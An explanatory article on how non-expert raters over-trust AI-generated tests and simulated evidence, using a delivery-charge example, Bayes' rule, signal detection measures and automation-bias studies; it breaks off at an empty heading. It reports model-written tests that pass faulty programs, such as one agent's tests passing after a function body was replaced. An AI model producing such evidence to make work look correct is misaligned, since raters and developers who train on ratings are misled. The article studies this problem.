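# How non-expert raters over-trust model-generated tests and simulated evidence

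## Generated tests, simulated outcomes and what a favourable result can show

Generated evidence is material that an AI model produces and a person, the rater, uses to decide whether an answer is right. It may be a set of test cases, the results of running them, or a description of what would happen if somebody acted on the answer. A non-expert rater is one who could not reliably judge the answer just by inspecting it, such as a shop owner with a program that sets her delivery charges, or a biologist with a statistical analysis that a coding agent ran for him. People use these judgments to decide what to install, publish and rely on. AI developers also collect them in bulk, because they train models partly on such ratings.

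Model-generated tests and simulated evidence are informative, but how informative depends on facts about the tests or the simulation that a rater seldom sees.

### Why raters look at behaviour instead of code

Even specialists find it difficult to spot a fault in a program by reading it. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database query that should return the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One faulty version lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names that appear in both lists. The code looks reasonable. But on a tiny table in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, it returns "Alice", and anyone who understands the request can see that neither Alice has both. Because people can judge the output without knowing the query language,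 11 people without programming skills could help Zhong and colleagues select correct queries through examples.

Outside the laboratory, people who have software generated for them judge it this way without prompting. In "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in 2025, a person describes a program in ordinary language and accepts the generated code with little or no review. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) drew 518 accounts of the practice from 101 blogs, forum posts and articles. Many of the people in them skipped testing or left the checking to the AI tool, and some could build a product but not debug it. People who write publicly about their habits are not a typical sample, so the same three researchers followed up with a survey.

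*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders: 54 non-developers with no programming training, 54 novices and 54 professional developers. The median response to "I usually run the code once to see if it works" was 4 on a five-point agreement scale in every group, so judging code by running it is not limited to non-experts. But non-developers tended to agree that they sometimes give up on debugging because they cannot understand the code (median 4, against 2 for professionals), and they were more inclined to send the tool a new prompt than to look for the error themselves. About 45% of professionals said that they always check generated code before use, and the only respondents who said they never do were non-developers.

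Non-developers, like the other two groups, tended to agree that generated code can look correct and then behave incorrectly. They also gave a median of 4 to the statement that they test or review the code carefully before using it. For someone without training, this probably means trying the program out, though the questionnaire data do not establish that. All of these answers are self-reported, and the experience groups are imprecise. Of 96 participants whose answers the researchers could match across four weeks, a quarter put themselves in a different group the second time. Once the analysis accounted for how much people used the tools and how much they coded without them, hours of independent coding predicted checking, but group membership no longer did.

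Expertise in another field does not remove the difficulty. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 accounts by researchers who program, each about one task done with an AI tool. The researchers described running the code in 52.8% of the accounts and using an automated test in about 3%. Scientists often write code to explore data or to simulate systems that they cannot observe directly, so they may have no correct result to compare the output with. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) reports on biologists who directed an agent through analyses of their own data. It counts 32 moments when a participant could not tell what the agent had done or what state the analysis was in. Participants turned to the checks of a built-in AI reviewer on 18 occasions, and those checks are themselves generated evidence.

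Lack of skill is probably not the only reason people look at an app's behaviour instead of its code. In *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), an experiment that recorded brain activity while people built apps, the same participants looked at less code when the tool did more of the work. They viewed the running app in 83% of their work cycles with a coding agent and in 47% with a non-agentic assistant. When they moved away from the AI's output, they went to the code 32% of the time with the agent and 76% of the time with the assistant.

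Trying a program out can work well when the rater knows the subject. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman with no software background who used a tool to build an app for managing school trips, then tested the app and had its bugs fixed. This is a single case, and a favourable one, because she was solving a problem from her own workplace and knew what the app should do. A rater without that knowledge has to get the standard of correctness from elsewhere, increasingly from a model.

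### The forms that generated evidence takes

Suppose an online shop has the rule "orders of $50 or more ship free, unless the parcel weighs over 20 kg". The owner, who cannot read code, asks a model for a program that applies it. The program she gets has two faults. It charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50, and it ignores weight, so heavy parcels ship free when the order is above $50.

The simplest thing to show a rater is an input with its output, such as an $80 order with a 2 kg parcel as the input and free delivery as the output. Nothing on the screen nudges her towards an answer, but working out whether the output is right takes effort. Zhong and colleagues kept their example tables to 30 records at most, because an example is no use to a rater if the correct answer takes an hour to work out.

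In a generated test, a model also writes the expected result, which is the output that counts as correct for that input. A tool can ask the rater whether the test is right before she relies on it. The system described in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) asks, for instance, whether a function that recognises two lower-case words joined by an underscore should accept "aa_bb_cc". The user answers yes, no or undefined, and in one version can also type in the correct output. The user study had 15 participants, all programmers, so it is an inference that lay raters could answer such questions equally well. That inference is plausible only where the subject is as familiar as delivery charges.

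More often the rater gets a pass/fail report saying that three tests ran and all three passed. She can read it quickly but can check almost nothing, because it omits the inputs and expected results. A warning about the report's limits may not help much. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) told 36 people who knew at least basic Python that a set of hidden checks covered only basic functionality. The participants still failed to resolve 43 of the 71 defects that passed those checks.

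A written condition states what must hold whenever something happens, not just for one particular input. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) presents a notation for such conditions, designed for people who build web apps without reading code. In its motivating example, a customer enters a promotional code on a shopping page and the message "Discount applied!" appears, but the new total is neither displayed nor stored. Someone trying the page might well believe the message. The fault is exposed by the condition that clicking the button must update both the displayed and the stored total. The tool analyses the code without running it and reports whether the condition passes or fails. In the evaluation, it found all 30 faults that the researchers had planted in four apps. This result concerns only the checker, and somebody still has to think of the right condition. For the delivery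 program, the useful one would be that no parcel over 20 kg ever ships free.

A simulated outcome is a model's account of what would follow if someone acted on the answer. For the shop, the account might be that customers add small items in the first month to reach the free-delivery threshold, and shipping costs stay within budget. Such accounts suit advice and plans, which can't be run like a program. Researchers have also used them in training, by showing raters the simulated consequences before they score an answer. When a program passes a test, even a poor one, it has actually produced the output, whereas the events in a simulated month haven't happened. If the model overlooks heavy parcels, shipping costs will appear to stay within budget whether or not they would in practice.

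### From "it passed" to "it is right"

Suppose the shop owner receives three generated tests with the program, all for 2 kg parcels. The table lists them alongside the rule and adds one order that no test covers.

| Order | Program's output | Expected result in the test | Verdict | Correct under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80, 2 kg | free | free | pass | free |
| $30, 2 kg | charge | charge | pass | charge |
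| $50, 2 kg | charge | charge | pass | free |
| $80, 25 kg | free | no test | none | charge |

The report shows three out of three tests passing despite two problems. The $50 test is a wrong case because its expected result does not match what the task requires. The heavy parcel is a missing case because the task covers it but no test examines it.

A rater who concludes from this that the program is right is relying on an argument with three premises, whether or not she has put them into words:

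1. The expected results are right.
2. The tests cover the cases that matter.
3. The tests do not share the answer's mistakes.

Expected results are wrong often enough to matter. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports 151 errors in model-written test suites run against the code from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Many of the tests had incorrect expectations about what the code should do. Taken alone, though, a wrong expected result usually makes a correct program fail, which is a different problem from the one in the table. A correct delivery program would ship the $50 order free and so fail the $50 test. The wrong test helps a wrong program pass only when the program makes the same error on the same input, as the one in the table does.

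Gaps in test coverage are harder to notice. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes tasks in which an agent writes tests and the evaluators then break the program to see whether the tests fail. In one task, they replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with a line that returns zero. GPT-5.4's tests still passed because they used a mailbox whose messages had all been seen already, where doing nothing is the correct behaviour. The evaluators commonly found that agents' tests followed the expected path and rarely checked what should not happen or what should stay unchanged. The example of three 2 kg parcels shows the same problem on a small scale. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 demonstration in which researchers expanded a widely used test suite 80-fold. Measured success across 26 models fell by up to roughly 19 to 29%, and the ranking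 of the models changed. Some of the programs that had passed the original suite contained errors it did not test for.

The third premise is needed because raters hardly ever know whether the expected results are right and the tests cover everything that matters. If both were true, a pass would be conclusive and the third premise would add nothing. Raters see that the program and the tests agree, and they take the agreement as a sign that both are sound. Agreement supports that conclusion only if the two could easily have disagreed. Vir and colleagues point to test generators that work from the existing code. A model that reads the delivery program and writes down what it does with a $50 order will write "charge" as the expected result. The same thing can happen without any copying if one model reads "$50 or more" as "more than $50" both when it writes the program and when it writes the tests.

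### How much a pass is worth

None of the premises is usually certain, so it helps to ask by how much a pass should move the rater. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer most simply in terms of odds, the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if right) / P(pass if wrong)

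P(pass if right) is the share of right answers that would pass these tests, and P(pass if wrong) is the share of wrong answers that would. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the first share divided by the second. Suppose 60% of the programs a rater sees are right, so the odds before testing are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose also that 95% of right programs pass, and the other 5% fail because the tests contain wrong expected results. If 30% of wrong programs pass, the multiplier is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and a pass raises the odds to 4.75, a probability of about 83%. If 80% of wrong programs pass, the multiplier is only about 1.2, and a pass raises the odds to about 1.8, a probability of about 64%.

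Counting programs gives the same figures. Of 100 programs, 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and 57 of the right ones pass. With strict tests, 12 wrong programs also pass, so 57 of the 69 passing programs are right (about 83%). With lax tests, 32 wrong programs pass, so 57 of 89 are right (about 64%). The rater sees the same report in both cases. How much a pass should raise her confidence depends on how often the tests fail wrong programs. If wrong programs also passed 95% of the time, a pass would leave her confidence at the initial 60%. For a pass to raise it from 60% to 95%, the tests would have to let through no more than about 7.5% of wrong programs.

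The number of tests affects the result only through these two rates. Multiplying the odds again for every further pass is valid only if each new test has a fresh chance of catching whatever the earlier ones missed. Fifty more orders with 2 kg parcels would make the report longer but could never reveal the weight fault.

Researchers who build test sets measure both rates under other names. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of problems from programming competitions, defines the true positive rate as the share of correct solutions that pass and the true negative rate as the share of incorrect solutions that the tests reject. P(pass if wrong) is one minus the true negative rate. *CodeContests+* (2025) links the two rates to the first two premises. A low true positive rate points to incorrect tests, and a low true negative rate points mainly to poor coverage. Neither rate reveals shared mistakes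 if the wrong solutions in the sample come from people who had nothing to do with the tests. A rater needs the rate for the wrong answers she will actually see.

Current models' tests accept right answers much less often than the 95% assumed above. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 software problems. They ran the tests on 82,579 proposed fixes, which they had already sorted into correct and incorrect using the official tests. The last column below applies the formula to their averages, again starting from 60%. The results are lower bounds, because a run without a usable verdict counts as neither an acceptance nor a rejection. They are also rough, because the averages hide large differences between problems.

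| Model writing the tests | Correct fixes accepted | Incorrect fixes rejected | Probability right after a pass, from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | about 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | about 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | about 87% |

A pass from any of the three is fairly good evidence that a fix is correct, but the stricter suites also reject many correct fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests reject half of them. For only 9.2% of the problems, that model's tests reproduced the original problem, accepted every correct fix and rejected every incorrect one. This was the best result among the 12 agent configurations that Lu and colleagues compared.

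Other measurements are less encouraging. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone. Depending on the model, the suites passed a correct human-written program in 30 to 56% of cases and failed 13 to 84% of wrong programs. The 13% figure, for Claude Fable 5, is very imprecise because it comes from only seven code repositories, with an interval of 1 to 29%. If it held, and if all the wrong programs that did not fail had passed, that model's suites would pass wrong programs more often than correct ones, and a pass would be a reason to lower one's confidence in a program. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports that when one coding agent's fix passed a test the agent had chosen itself, the fix was wrong in 25 to 34% of runs.

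These rates are averages over many tasks for a kind of test suite, and a rater who knows nothing more about the suite in front of her can do no better than use them. Reading the tests can completely change the calculation. A correct delivery program ships the $50 order free, so it could not pass all three tests in the shop owner's report. P(pass if right) is therefore zero for that suite, and three passes out of three prove that the program is wrong. The shop owner can see this without reading code by comparing the $50 test with the rule.

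## What counts as over-trust and how it is measured

A rater over-trusts a set of tests if a pass raises her odds by more than Bayes' rule warrants. A pass from the lax tests in the earlier example should take her from 60% to about 64%. If she ends up 90% sure, she has multiplied her odds by 6 instead of about 1.2. She under-trusts tests if a pass raises her odds by less than the rule warrants, such as when she stays at 60% after a pass from the strict tests, which should take her to about 83%.

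Researchers cannot observe this weighing directly. They can record how much people say they trust the evidence, whether people follow it and how often people are wrong, but none of these is the same as over-trust.

### Trust, reliance and error

Stated trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people in a questionnaire how far they agree that a system is reliable or that they like using it for decisions. Reliance is behaviour, and a rater relies on a test report to the extent that it changes what she accepts. Neither is a fault in itself. A person can rely on good tests to the right degree, or praise poor tests in a questionnaire and then ignore them.

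*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. How often people agree with the AI does not show whether they can do this, because when the AI is usually right, someone who agrees with everything will score well without judging any of the advice.

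Over-trust also differs from error. Even the strict tests let through 12 wrong programs in the earlier batch of 100. A rater who is 83% sure of each program that passes, and for whom that is good enough, will accept all 12 without over-trusting the tests. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) draws this distinction for AI advice in general. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be correct, so a person who follows usually good advice counts as over-reliant when it happens to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance depends on whether the AI's expected performance was better than the person's own. Over-trust can also occur without error. If the shop owner accepts a correct delivery program because of a report that would have looked the same for a faulty one, she has over-trusted the report, although no harm comes of it.

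A single decision therefore seldom proves over-trust, unless the evidence has a fault that the rater could have seen, as with the $50 test that contradicts the delivery rule. Otherwise, researchers need many judgments and a benchmark to compare them with. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses as its benchmark an ideal decision-maker who draws the correct Bayesian conclusions from the same information. People over-rely if they follow the AI more often than this ideal decision-maker would. Researchers can also calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. If the real person still does worse, the remaining loss comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions, not from how often they followed it.

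### How accuracy can hide false acceptances

In a hypothetical example, two groups of raters judge the same 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. One group sees only the answers, and the other also sees generated tests.

| | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 60 | 42 | 57 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 40 | 12 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 77% |
| False rejection rate | 30% | 5% |
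| False acceptance rate | 30% | 50% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 78% | 74% |

If a study reported only accuracy, the tests would appear to be a success, because with them, raters accept 15 more right answers and only 8 more wrong ones. But the share of accepted answers that are wrong also rises, from 22% to 26%, so anyone who installs or publishes whatever the raters accept gets a slightly worse selection.

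The tests remove 15 false rejections and add 8 false acceptances. If a false acceptance is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as a false rejection, the raters would have done better without the tests. For the shop owner, rejecting a correct program means another round of prompting, whereas accepting a faulty one means losing money on every heavy parcel until somebody notices.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of answers. If only 30 of the 100 answers were right and both groups accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, accuracy would still be 70% without tests but would fall to 63.5% with them. The false acceptance rate with tests would be 50% in both experiments. The proportion of wrong answers an experimenter chooses therefore partly determines whether the tests appear to help, and that proportion may be quite different in the raters' everyday work.

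### Better judgment or a greater readiness to say "right"

Two things change at once in the table, and signal detection theory separates them. The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of how right it looks. Right answers tend to give a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two overlap, and the rater says "right" whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers give, in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

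d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right answers that the rater accepts, and F is her false acceptance rate. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.524, z(0.30) is about −0.524 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. A criterion of zero means the rater favors neither "right" nor "wrong", and a negative one means she is ready to say "right" on a weaker impression.

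Without tests, H is 0.70 and F is 0.30, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.05 and a criterion of 0. With tests, H is 0.95 and F is 0.50, so sensitivity rises to about 1.64 and the criterion falls to about −0.82. The tests help raters tell right answers from wrong ones, but they also make raters much more willing to say "right", which accounts for all the increase in false acceptances. If the raters had gained the same sensitivity but kept their criterion at 0, they would have accepted about 48 right answers and 8 wrong ones, with an accuracy of about 79% and a false acceptance rate of about 21%.

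Because most of the answers are right, a rater who wants only to maximise accuracy should shift her criterion a little towards "right". At a sensitivity of 1.64, the best criterion for this purpose is ln(40/60)/1.64, or about −0.25. A criterion of −0.82 would suit someone for whom a false rejection was about 2.6 times as bad as a false acceptance, but for the shop owner a false acceptance is worse. These calculations assume that the rater's impressions follow two bell curves of equal width. That is a rough approximation when she sees only a pass or a fail, and with so little information she may not be able to adjust her criterion so finely.

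*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) applies the method to analysts who had to tell real images from AI-generated ones. After training, their sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the criterion shifted by a small amount that was not statistically significant. This suggests they did not just learn to answer "AI" more often, which was a risk because the training session contained 50 generated images and only 7 real ones. Ideally, generated tests would produce roughly the same pattern, though the study did not involve any.

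The measures need a reasonable number of judgments per person. A rater who accepts every right answer in a short session has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), in which each participant classified 18 videos as AI-generated or human-made, applied a standard correction to the rates before calculating sensitivity and criterion.

### What the tests changed

A false acceptance rate is hard to interpret without the rate for unassisted raters who judge the same wrong answers, because some faults are hard for almost anyone to spot. In the example, raters who see the tests accept 50% of the wrong answers and unassisted raters accept 30%. If the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, the tests account for the difference of 20 percentage points.

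Even this comparison can hide where the harm occurs. Suppose that half of the 40 wrong answers pass their tests and that the assisted raters simply follow the report, accepting the 20 that pass and rejecting the 20 that fail. If the unassisted raters accept 6 answers in each half, the tests lower false acceptance from 30% to zero among the answers that fail and raise it from 30% to 100% among those that pass. Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own judgment, would produce this pattern.

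Some researchers compare each person's judgments before and after seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a decision as over-reliance only if the person was right at first, the AI's advice was wrong, and the person then switched to the wrong answer. With generated tests, a rater would meet this definition if she correctly rejected a program, then accepted it after seeing that it passed the tests. The measure leaves out wrong programs she would have accepted without the tests. Asking for a judgment before showing the test results may also make her treat them differently from a rater who sees the program and results together.

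Researchers can estimate the same quantity indirectly by using separate groups. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares advised people with a control group and divides the actual change by the possible change. In the example, unassisted raters reject 14 of the 20 wrong answers that pass their tests. Assisted raters accept all 14, so the ratio is 100%.

Researchers can't tell from these counts what the raters believed. If 57 right and 20 wrong answers pass the tests, an answer that passes has a 74% chance of being right. A rater who believes the chance is 74% can reasonably accept the answer, provided that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. A rater who accepts it because she is 95% sure makes the same decision but over-trusts the tests, so researchers also have to ask raters how confident they are.

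The confidence gap is average stated confidence minus the share of judgments that are correct. The assisted raters are right 77% of the time, so if they were 90% confident on average, their gap would be 13 percentage points. If the unassisted raters were 72% confident, their gap would be 2 points, and the difference between the groups would suggest that the tests had raised confidence more than accuracy. But the average can mislead. A rater who is right 77% of the time and states 77% confidence in every judgment has no gap, even if she accepts half of the wrong answers. Comparing confidence with accuracy separately for answers that pass and answers that fail is more informative.

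### Do reviewers distrust AI work already?

Software developers often say they are wary of AI-written code, which might suggest that over-trust is the wrong thing to worry about. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least 10 AI-written changes. They answered matched questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. For AI-written changes, 61.1% said they require more evidence, 27.6% said about the same and 11.3% said less. Their answers to more specific questions also suggest greater caution about AI-written changes.

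| Response | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often suffices for approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases oneself is what most often suffices | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
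| Runs or inspects tests to verify complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |

These respondents use tests more when they review AI-written changes, but are less willing to treat the tests as sufficient. That is a reasonable way to handle tests of unknown quality. Of the 158 who described AI-written changes as harder to approve, 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence, such as shallow tests. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were also less willing to accept AI-generated revisions without further explanation, even when the revisions had passed automated checks. This was true for all eight types of change in the survey.

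The surveys record what people say they do, and their design may exaggerate the contrast between how people treat human and AI work. Respondents who answer the same question first about human work and then about AI work can tell which comparison interests the researchers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* treats its differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship, partly because the AI question always came second. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 50.2% named the same evidence as sufficient for both human and AI changes. More importantly for non-expert raters, the practitioners' main alternative to trusting tests is to reason through the code themselves. A person who cannot read code may be just as suspicious but have no alternative to the tests, although this is an inference from a survey of practitioners.

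Acceptance rates alone do not show whether developers over-trust AI-written code, because calculating a false acceptance rate requires knowing which accepted changes were wrong. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) finds that projects on the code-hosting site GitHub accepted 83.8% of changes written with coding agents and 91.0% of changes written by people. Most of the rejections were for project-related reasons, such as another developer having already made the change, rather than flaws in the code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted human reviewers' code suggestions at a rate 39.9 percentage points higher than those of AI agents. Incorrect code was the most common reason for leaving an agent's suggestion unused, so much of this difference may reflect quality.

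Experiments can compare attitude and behaviour more directly. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people with programming experience nine real code changes, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject it. Participants saw only the recommendation for three changes, the recommendation and written reasons for another three, and the recommendation, written reasons and explanations attached to particular pieces of code for the other three.

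| Shown with the recommendation | Mean stated trust, out of 5 | Decisions that agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Reasons and explanations in the code | 3.99 | 77.5% |

Participants said they trusted the system most when it gave the fullest explanations, but they agreed with it most when it gave only reasons. The extra detail may have given people more to object to, since every comment that the researchers coded as doubt or disagreement about the AI's rationale came from the condition with the fullest explanations. The evidence that trust and agreement diverged is weak, because neither differed significantly between the two conditions that included reasons after correction for multiple comparisons. A programming error also paired some code changes with some conditions more often than it should have.

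The experiment also cannot show over-trust, because the AI's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision, so agreement always counted as correct. Gao and colleagues could not measure how often people follow a wrong recommendation, and they suggest adding flawed recommendations in future work.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 385 developers each reviewed a set of code changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was sometimes incorrect. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI, and they controlled for whether the revision was correct. They found no statistically supported effect of the label on the decisions. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex,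 and there was no statistically supported sign that this depended on the label.

Labels could still matter, even though no effect was detected. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 37 students accepted changes labeled as machine-written slightly less often. They also describe a study in which 28 participants checked and repaired code differently when they knew a language model had written it. Still, the largest of these experiments gives little reason to expect that general wariness of AI will protect reviewers from wrong revisions.

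The complexity result does not by itself establish over-trust either, because complex code may make reviewers worse at telling right revisions from wrong ones, or it may make them more likely to accept any revision. These two problems call for different remedies. Non-expert raters may be at least as vulnerable, since almost any code is complex to someone who cannot read it. This too is an inference, because Singh and colleagues varied the difficulty of the code and not the reviewers' skill.

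## Automation bias and anchoring on evidence shown first

Psychologists studied misplaced reliance on machines long before raters used model-generated tests. In the 1990s, as flight computers took over route planning and fault detection, Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, asked whether aids meant to reduce human error also created new errors. They found such errors and called the pattern automation bias. Medical researchers later applied the term to doctors who use diagnostic software.

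### Errors of omission and commission

In *Automation*, her report to NASA on this research, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid without checking it against other available information, or despite that information contradicting it.

A rater makes an omission error with generated tests when she concludes that nothing is wrong because no test failed. The shop owner does this if she sees three passes and so doesn't think about heavy parcels. A rater makes a commission error when she has a reason to doubt the answer, but sees a pass and decides that her doubt must be mistaken. She can also make one by rejecting a good answer, if a wrong test case makes a correct program fail and she believes the result. Automation bias can therefore raise both the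 false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate.

A report without failures may be especially risky because it gives a favourable verdict and no warnings. In medicine, automation bias is reportedly strongest when the software classifies a case as normal (*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, 2019).

Researchers differ in how they use the terms "automation bias" and "complacency". In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias only to wrong advice, and link missing advice to complacency, which means monitoring an aid too little because it usually works.

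### The same flight task with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared how 80 undergraduates performed a simulated flight task, half with a computer aid and half without. According to Skitka's report to NASA, each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the symbol passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. The aid monitored the system, announced these events and recommended a response.

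There were 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid gave no message for six of them and a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six with no message | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
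| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Both groups faced the same six events, so the difference in missed events is strong evidence that the aid made people less vigilant. The 65% figure has no comparison group, since people without an aid cannot follow its instructions. It is still striking, because every wrong instruction contradicted an instrument that was on the same screen and that the students knew was accurate. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

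Overestimating the aid's reliability does not seem to explain the errors. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but the students on average estimated both figures at about 82%. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, although this is only a correlation.

Overall, the students did better with the aid than without it, because it was usually right. Someone who followed it every time would have responded correctly to 88 events, more than the unaided students did. But the instruments were always right, so students who checked them after each message, and kept watching them when there was no message, could have done better still.

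Professional pilots made similar errors in a flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

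A person may make a commission error because she never checks the other instruments, or because she checks them and gives the computer more weight. Skitka tested which explanation was right with three written scenarios, about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant. A total of 200 students read conflicting information from the computer and the gauges, learned how reliable each was, and chose which to follow. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check the other instruments.

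If raters behave like the students, most of those who accept a wrong expected result have not compared it with the task. This inference rests on hypothetical choices by students who had exact reliability figures and nothing else to attend to. It also assumes that raters could recognise the contradiction if they looked, but non-experts may not be able to read a test, whereas the students could all read a gauge.

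### Workload, training and expertise

Parasuraman and Manzey's review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), finds that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Skitka's students were in this situation, since they had to keep tracking the target throughout. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, they have several things to do and they are at the end of a shift. A paid rater near the end of a long queue of answers is in a similar position, unlike the shop owner, who has only one program to judge.

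However, people can follow wrong advice even without a heavy workload. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed research with a focus on healthcare, most of which showed that decision aids improved performance overall. In four studies they pooled, incorrect advice raised the risk of a commission error by a relative 26% compared with having no aid, so a 20% risk would become about 25%. Participants in three of those four studies had only one task.

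Telling people to check an automated aid appears to do little. In a second flight experiment, Skitka assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs and gave them one of three kinds of training. Students told only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Those taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group.

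None of the training reduced omission errors, and neither did a second crew member or the word "Verify" beside each instruction, possibly because a missing instruction, unlike a wrong one, gives people nothing to check. Explaining the problem to raters might therefore help them more with wrong test cases than with missing ones. But watching gauges, as the students did, is a very different task from reading tests, and even after the best training the students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

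Expertise reduces the errors but does not prevent them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review published in October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

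| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones and has no unassisted baseline, so the drop in accuracy includes any help that the right suggestions gave. Even so, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Non-expert raters would probably follow wrong suggestions at least as readily as the inexperienced radiologists did, but this extrapolates beyond the range of experience in the study.

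Familiarity with an aid, unlike expertise in the task, may increase over-reliance. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a healthcare trade article that draws on Goddard and colleagues' review, notes that people rely less on technology as their experience and confidence in their own decisions grow. But clinicians who become used to a technology may start to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information from it.

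Language models could make automation bias more likely, because fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the output deserves. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. To learn whether fluency increases this bias, researchers would have to compare how people respond to the same wrong advice in fluent prose and as a bare verdict.

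### How anchoring and confirmation bias differ

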